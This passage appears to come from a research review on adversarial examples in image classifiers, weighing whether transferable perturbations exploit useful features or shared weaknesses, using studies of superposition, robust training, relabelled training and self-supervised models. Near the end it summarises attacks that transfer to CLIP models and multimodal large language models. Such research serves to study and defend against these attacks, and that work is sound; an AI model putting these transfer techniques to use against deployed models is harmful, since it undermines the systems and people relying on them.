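All three models correctly assign the input (1, 0.4, 0) to class 1. For an attack on C towards class 2, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1), and its overlaps with the three class directions are −1, 1 and −1.41. Scaled to a total size of 0.4, the perturbation lowers the first number by 0.2, raises the second by 0.2 and lowers the third by 0.28. The new input is (0.8, 0.6, −0.28), and class 1 still has the most evidence.

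| Model | Scores for classes 1 and 2, before | Scores for classes 1 and 2, after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.8 | class 2 |
| D | 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.8 | class 2 |
| E | 1.0 and 0.4 | 1.0 and 0.4 | class 1 |

The attack transfers perfectly to D and has no effect on E, where the change to the third number exactly cancels the other two.

Only part of the perturbation carries useful signal. Raising the second number adds real evidence for class 2, which a new model could learn from. Lowering the third number works only through interference. If the attacker lowers that number by 0.45 and leaves the others alone, C and D both classify the input as class 2, even though the evidence for class 1 and class 2 is unchanged. Two models can therefore share a weakness that doesn't help tell those classes apart.

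The proportions of the mixture depend on how tightly the network packs its classes. If the class directions are equal in length, evenly spread and nearly at right angles, the two classes involved in an attack account for a share of the squared perturbation roughly equal to the number of dimensions divided by the number of classes. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, that share would be about one third, and the remaining two thirds would be interference.

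### Correlated data and shared arrangements

C and D share their weakness because the example gave them matching arrangements. Something would have to cause separately trained networks to arrive at the same arrangement, and Stevinson and colleagues tested whether correlations in the data could do so. In the first condition, the evidence for each class appeared independently. In the second, classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together.

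| Evidence for different classes | Similarity of arrangements | Transfer, 2025 version | Transfer, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.23 | 18% | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 32% | 33% |
| Ring | 0.88 | 94% | 98% |

The similarity scores come from the 2025 version of the paper, which used seven classes in two dimensions. They compare the angles between classes in one model with the corresponding angles in another, so rotation doesn't affect them. Transfer varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in the paired condition, but the order of the three conditions is the same in both versions.

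Stevinson and colleagues propose that a network arranges features that often appear together so that they interfere as little as possible. With independent evidence, almost any arrangement is possible, and each training run produces a different one. With the ring, the arrangements can differ little except by rotation.

These results count against the simplest shared-features argument. In the 2025 version, every network was more than 95% accurate, and all the networks within a condition had the same useful evidence. If sharing useful features were enough for transfer, attacks should have transferred well in all three conditions. They mostly failed when the evidence was independent, so how a model stores its features matters as well as which features it uses.

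Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. To show that it isn't necessary, they trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The network solved the task perfectly by representing its inputs as waves of a few frequencies, stored at right angles to each other. Attacks still worked by distorting those waves, but 0% of them transferred to networks that used other frequencies. Each network's frequencies were useful for the task, so this is another case where useful features have a weakness that isn't shared between models.

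### What happens in image classifiers

The theory is harder to test on photographs because nobody knows every feature that a network has learned. Stevinson and colleagues worked around this by forcing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 through a narrow layer just before the output. In the 2025 version, they did this to vision transformers trained from five random starts. As the layer became narrower, perturbations transferred more often between the networks, and the networks tended to arrange the classes similarly, with cats close to dogs.

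Another possible explanation for the rise in transfer is that the networks became more fragile. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81% with ten dimensions to 54% with two, and they also became easier to fool directly. Perturbations transfer more easily to a fragile target, even one that has little in common with the source.

The 2026 version covers four image datasets and three architectures, but it measures the structure of attacks instead of transfer rates. It tests how well an attack's effect inside the narrow layer predicts its pattern in the image, excluding the original and target classes. For transformers on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 2/255, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Interference between classes therefore describes attacks well when the layer is very narrow, but poorly when every class could have its own dimension.

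Widening the layer also did little for robustness. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that low capacity isn't what makes the networks vulnerable. But the result also means interference between classes in the last layer can't be the main cause, since the network with ten dimensions was about as easy to fool. Interference between other features in earlier layers might be the main cause, but the experiment didn't measure it.

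The shared arrangement also depended on how the networks had been trained. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on more than 14 million images, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the classes were about equally spaced, in an order that differed between random starts. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange the classes similarly because the same pairs of classes are hard for them to distinguish. If so, this source of transfer should weaken as models stop confusing classes, but the researchers report no transfer rates for the pretrained networks.

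### Can superposition explain the signal too?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested robustness in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks packed in more features and became easier to attack, apart from a dip where features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features.

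They then compared ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a large set of rarely active features. The autoencoders approximated robust networks' activity more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images perturbed with PGD activated 2.8 times as many of these features as ordinary images, as we would expect if the attack changes many features at once.

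They couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real network, so their experiments don't show that superposition makes real networks vulnerable. They also didn't test transfer or relabelled training, and only offer explanations for them. They propose that perturbations transfer when two models superpose the same features, and that this happens because networks tend to overlap features that seldom appear together. They suggest that relabelled training works because perturbations "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits".

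If the second conjecture is right, perturbations that exploit interference carry signal, and superposition doesn't support only the weakness side of the debate. The three-class case is partly consistent with this, because the best perturbation always included some real evidence for the target class.

### Robust training can align weaknesses

Models may also share weaknesses because they were trained for the same goal. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with four adversarially trained ones. They recorded whether raising each pixel value would increase the model's loss, reduce it or barely change it. The resulting maps were nearly unrelated between ordinary models, and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained models had similar maps even when their architectures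 differed, and their sensitive pixels were concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture.

Transfer followed the same pattern, but the rates were low. Under untargeted PGD attacks with a limit of 4/255, perturbations made on one robust model fooled other robust models 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks on these models succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time, so transferred attacks were on average about 18% as successful as direct attacks. Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that model every time but the other ordinary models only 2.8% of the time.

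Purifiers try to clean an image before a classifier receives it. In the paper's most striking result, perturbations made through one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against eight other purifiers and the undefended classifier. However, every purifier passed its output to the same classifier, a ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, because attacks made through a simple averaging filter succeeded less than 14% of the time against four of the five purifiers based on diffusion models. But the result still shows transfer between cleaning methods, not between independently trained classifiers.

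The maps of ordinary models are hard to reconcile with the MNIST results, where boundaries were close together even in random directions. Photographs have far more pixels and allow many more ways of telling classes apart, so ordinary models may agree less about them. In the maps of robust models, the shared weaknesses lie on the objects themselves, which suggests that these weaknesses are at least partly features. But a map shows where a model is sensitive, and a new model might still learn nothing from changes made there.

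### The case for features

Transfer alone can't show whether adversarial perturbations exploit features or faults, because training on the same task could give two models the same fault. The argument for features therefore relies mainly on relabelled training, in which new models learn a good deal from ordinary perturbations and almost nothing from ones built not to transfer. This suggests that attacks find useful patterns by default.

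One objection to the link between superposition and vulnerability is that packing more features into a layer gives an attacker more features to exploit, so the network might be easier to fool even if interference played no part.

The objection doesn't work well against the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, where interference predicts both whether attacks succeed and the direction of each perturbation. It is much stronger for real networks. For example, the extra features that PGD activated in ResNet-18 could be how the attack works or just a consequence of it.

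### When is interference a useful feature?

The two views are closer than they seem, because the correlations that give models the same arrangement can also make interference informative. In the three-class case, C treats evidence for class 3 partly as evidence for class 1. This is an error if the two kinds of evidence are independent. But if evidence for class 3 usually appears alongside strong evidence for class 1, it helps to predict class 1, and Ilyas and colleagues' definition would count it as a useful feature. The same perturbation, applied to the same model, could therefore exploit a weakness that carries no useful signal in one dataset and a useful but fragile feature in another.

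It is unclear which case is more common. If networks mostly overlap features that seldom appear together, as Gorton and Lewis assume, interference will usually be misleading, and models could share much of it without sharing any useful signal. The image classifiers are evidence for the opposite case, because cats were close to dogs in their narrow layer. The two animals look alike, so a pattern that suggests "cat" also makes "dog" more likely than "truck".

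Relabelled training on the synthetic task could help decide between these possibilities, but neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis ran it in these papers. Using the whole perturbation wouldn't be enough, because under both views the new model would score highly. With random labels, the average perturbation towards a class changes each input number roughly in proportion to the weight the source model gives it when scoring that class. A simple new model would therefore learn much the same weights and become nearly as accurate as the source.

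A better test would undo every change to the evidence for the original and target classes, so that only the interference remains. It would also need a control in which the evidence is independent but the experimenter gives every network the same arrangement.

| Perturbations, interference only | Transfer | Score if interference is only a weakness | Score if it can be a useful feature |
|---|---|---|---|
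| Independent evidence, separate arrangements | low | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |
| Independent evidence, imposed arrangement | high | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |
| Ring of correlated evidence | high | no better than guessing | above guessing |

The second row would show a shared weakness with no useful signal, which the rotation result implies is possible. The views differ only on the third row, where the networks develop a common arrangement on their own. An above-chance score in that row would mean that the correlations behind the transfer also put signal into the interference.

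## Does the signal help models trained in other ways?

The relabelled-training scores so far all come from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern can help this kind of training without being a real feature of the classes. They gave the example of a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that the network connects it with a chosen class. In their view, a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

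The three self-supervised methods tested need no labels because the training task comes from the images themselves. Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to represent the two copies similarly to each other and differently from other images. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images.

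None of these tasks involves choosing a class, so Li and colleagues scored each trained network by freezing it, training a linear classifier on its internal outputs, and measuring the classifier's accuracy on test images.

### Relative usefulness

Some methods score lower than others even when they train on ordinary images, so Li and colleagues divide by the ordinary score. For a training method T and a kind of feature g,

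relative usefulness = (accuracy when T trains on images containing only g) / (accuracy when T trains on the original images)

A feature's worst case is its lowest relative usefulness across all the training methods. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if this value is high.

They published only ratios for this experiment, but elsewhere they report that a contrastive network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached 78.5% accuracy. If that is the same network, their ratio of 0.433 for contrastive learning on non-robust features corresponds to an accuracy of about 34% (0.433 × 78.5%). The ratios for the other methods were 0.914 (supervised), 0.512 (diffusion) and 0.307 (masked).

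To make each training image, they took an image x and a randomly chosen second image. They altered the second image until a supervised network represented it much like x, then gave it x's label. The non-robust set used an ordinary network and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The robust set used an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues report these values of relative usefulness, where Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

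| Dataset and features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst case is 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the paper gives 0.134 and 0.672, but these aren't the lowest values in their rows. By the paper's definition, they should be 0.074 and 0.691, which makes the gap slightly wider.

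Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. Other researchers still cite the finding this way; *Natural Jammers* (2026), for example, says it shows that these features are useful only under supervised objectives. "Only" is too strong for CIFAR-10, where 34% accuracy under contrastive learning would be more than three times the 10% expected from guessing.

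### Is the comparison fair?

The worst case is a strict standard, since adding another training method can lower it but never raise it. But the gap also appears in the average over the four methods, where the CIFAR-10 ratios are 0.54 for non-robust features and 0.85 for robust ones.

The robust features helped all four methods even though they came from a supervised network. Extracting the non-robust features from a supervised network, as Li and colleagues did, therefore need not favour supervised learning.

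A more serious problem is that the two sets differ in what a person can see. Li and colleagues put no size limit on the changes in the robust set, so the visible content could change to match the label. In the non-robust set, the limit of 0.5 left the second image almost intact, and its visible content was unrelated to the label. A self-supervised network trained on the non-robust set could learn a good representation of that visible content and still score badly, because the linear classifier also had to learn from the new labels.

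In supervised learning, a network has to learn the perturbation to predict the label, because nothing else in the image predicts it. Self-supervised methods don't use labels, so the network has less reason to learn the perturbation. In masked image modelling, for example, the network reduces its error by predicting pixel values. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread over 3,072 values has a mean square of about 0.00008, while CIFAR-10 pixel values have a variance of about 0.06, so the perturbation is only about 0.1% of what the network could learn to predict. Contrastive learning crops images and alters their colours at random, which may damage a faint pattern before the network can learn it.

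The networks also differed in architecture. The supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNets, but the masked network was a small vision transformer and the diffusion model was a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs an image. The contrastive column is therefore the best guide to the effect of the training method alone.

### Perturbations from self-supervised networks

If self-supervised methods simply overlook faint patterns, they should also learn little from perturbations made on networks of their own kind. Li and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, starting from random noise instead of photographs. The table shows accuracy, not relative usefulness:

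| Network used to make the perturbations | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method learned most from its own kind of perturbation, as Li and colleagues expected. But even on their own perturbations, masked and diffusion training reached only 22% and 31%. Their low scores on the supervised perturbations may therefore be due more to how little they learn from faint patterns than to where the patterns came from.

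Contrastive learning can use faint patterns, since it reached 60% on its own. When the perturbations were added to photographs, as in the main experiment, the figure was 41.8%. That isn't far above the estimated 34% for contrastive learning on supervised perturbations, so the difficulty of the task could explain much of the apparent gap between the two methods.

The supervised column is better evidence for Li and colleagues. Supervised training should teach a network to use a pattern that predicts its labels, yet the supervised network scored only 18.7% on contrastive perturbations that started from noise. The score was still only 22.2% when they started from photographs, so the noise probably doesn't fully explain the low score, even though Kumano and colleagues' supervised network learned nothing useful from perturbed noise. Some of the signal in contrastive perturbations therefore seems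 hard for supervised training to use.

*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification (2024)* reports a similar limit for models that learn to recognise a single class.

### Do attacks transfer between training methods?

If non-robust features help only one training method, attacks that exploit them should transfer poorly to networks trained with the others. To test this, Li and colleagues attacked networks trained with each of the four methods through their linear classifiers, along with supervised networks of other architectures. They used the same classification loss for every attack and measured each target network's accuracy on the perturbed images.

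Attacks transferred well between supervised ResNet, DenseNet and Inception networks, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. Li and colleagues concluded that the training method affects transfer much more than the architecture does. They published the results as a heat map, with accuracies from about 10% to 80% but no figures for individual pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

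The targets' ordinary mistakes can't explain the poor transfer to self-supervised networks, because those mistakes make an attack look more successful. However, random steps in the masked and diffusion models may have made those two harder to attack, and therefore worse sources of attacks on other models.

A related experiment shows how much the choice of loss matters. Li and colleagues raised the contrastive loss of a network, with a limit of 4/255, and checked whether it still classified the images correctly:

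| What the attack changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.5% |
| Contrastive loss, with the usual random alterations and extra output layers | 70.3% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 59.8% |
| Distance between the representations of the original and perturbed image | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

The standard contrastive attack barely affected classification accuracy, but an attack that simply pushed the representation away from the original more than halved it. An attack can therefore fail on a new task because its goal suits that task poorly, even if a better attack would find a weakness in the network. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between training methods "is not absolute".

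### A link, or two local effects?

Signal and transfer both fall when the training method changes. This follows from the shared-features argument if different methods learn different useful patterns, because a perturbation made of patterns that only supervised networks use should help train only supervised networks and fool only those networks.

But the experiment compares models, not perturbations, so it has the same weakness as the five-architecture experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained in different ways probably share fewer patterns of every kind, so signal and transfer could both fall even if they come from different patterns.

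On CIFAR-10, diffusion models learned most from the supervised perturbations, followed by contrastive and then masked models. If signal and transfer are linked, attacks on supervised networks should transfer to the three kinds of model in the same order. This would be a finer test, but it can't be checked from the published results because they don't give transfer figures for each pair of training methods.

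The features can be real even if both effects are specific to a training method. A network that had learned only a backdoor mark would do no better than guessing on ordinary test images, because the mark doesn't appear in them. Supervised networks trained on non-robust features do well on ordinary images, and the fixed-shift test showed that robust feature leakage can't fully explain this. The patterns must therefore occur in ordinary images and predict the correct class there. In the four-coordinate example, coordinate 1 stays correlated with the label even if some training method gives it no weight.

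### Newer measurements of the transfer gap

Recent attacks often cross between training methods. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trained a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for each image it receives. Its goal was to disrupt the internal features of a self-supervised transformer, either DINO, which learns to represent different views of an image alike, or MAE, which uses masked image modelling. The generator never used labels. With a limit of 10/255, its perturbations fooled supervised ImageNet networks at these rates, compared with two earlier generator methods that used a supervised transformer of the same architecture:

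| Source | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 86.5% | 57.6% | 83.2% | 33.1% |
| MAE | 94.4% | 78.1% | 86.4% | 47.4% |
| Supervised, method CDA | 92.8% | 74.3% | 90.1% | 62.1% |
| Supervised, method BIA | 52.9% | 21.8% | 33.8% | 8.9% |

The generators had different objectives, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of how the source model was trained. But the gap between the two supervised rows is larger than the gap between the MAE row and the better supervised row. The attack method evidently matters a lot, and perturbations from a self-supervised source can still transfer to supervised networks.

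Transfer in the other direction can also be high. Huang and colleagues tested universal perturbations on nine CLIP models and included older perturbations made on supervised classifiers. The best of these removed 50.8% of the CLIP models' original accuracy on average, and the best earlier perturbation made on CLIP removed 51.6%. These averages are close partly because the supervised perturbation did best on datasets of small images such as CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it removed 30.9% of the accuracy, compared with 40.4% for the CLIP perturbation.

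Other measurements look more like those of Li and colleagues. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of synthetic images built on CLIP, on the supervised Swin transformer and on DINOv2, a later version of DINO. Perturbations made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28%, while those made on other networks fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time. Differences between training methods can't be the only cause of this gap, because they are the same in both directions.

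The lowest transfer rates come from *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), which describes almost blank images that a network represents much as it does a chosen picture. Images made for one CLIP model succeeded 93.9% of the time on that model but 0.6% of the time on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. This drop is weak evidence of a gap between training methods, because the rates between two CLIP models of slightly different design were also only 1.1% and 0.4%. The images are also not small changes to photographs, so they are at most indirect evidence about adversarial perturbations.

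Combining models trained in different ways seems to improve transfer. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made perturbations on CLIP, DINOv2 and a model that answers questions about images. Leaving out any of the three lowered the transfer rate, and leaving out CLIP lowered it most. The researchers think a perturbation made on models trained in one way overfits to that training method. But the target models also process images and text together, so leaving out CLIP may have lowered transfer most because CLIP resembled them most. Leaving out a model also makes the ensemble smaller, which usually lowers transfer however the models were trained.

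Many models that look independent start from the same self-supervised network. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of such networks and compared about 20,000 pairs that shared a starting network. Attacks that used only the shared network were often nearly as effective as attacks with full access to the target. High transfer between such classifiers therefore isn't evidence that attacks transfer between training methods. Shared pretraining also raised transfer in the deepfake-detector study.

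The newer results don't confirm a general gap. Li and colleagues compared losses on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 4/255, whereas the high rates come from larger perturbations and from attacks designed to work across many images or networks.

CLIP's representations also shift when a perturbation is too faint for a person to see, and *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) proposes using these shifts to detect attacks. But a perturbation can change a network's representations without making the network more likely to predict the target class.

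### High transfer with little signal?

Perturbations made on masked image models may transfer well yet carry little generalisable signal. Wu and colleagues fooled a supervised ResNet-50 78.1% of the time with perturbations made on MAE. But when Li and colleagues trained a supervised network on photographs perturbed using a masked network, it scored only 14.1%, little better than guessing. We would expect this if masked and supervised networks shared mostly useless patterns, like coordinate 3.

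The two experiments are too different to establish this. A limit of 10/255 would allow an ℓ2 change of about 2.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than four times the limit Li and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues also wanted only to disrupt the original image's features, which an attack can do without adding anything that resembles another class. Li and colleagues tried to make the masked network reconstruct a particular image, which may not have added much evidence about that image's class.

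A targeted version of the MAE attack would allow a direct test. Researchers could measure how often its perturbations make a supervised ResNet-50 predict the target class, then train a new ResNet-50 on the same perturbed images with shifted labels. For comparison, they would need a control set made on a supervised network, with the same limit on perturbation size and a similar transfer rate. If the MAE perturbations transferred often but training on them gave a score close to zero, while the control set gave a much higher score, that would suggest a shared weakness without useful signal.
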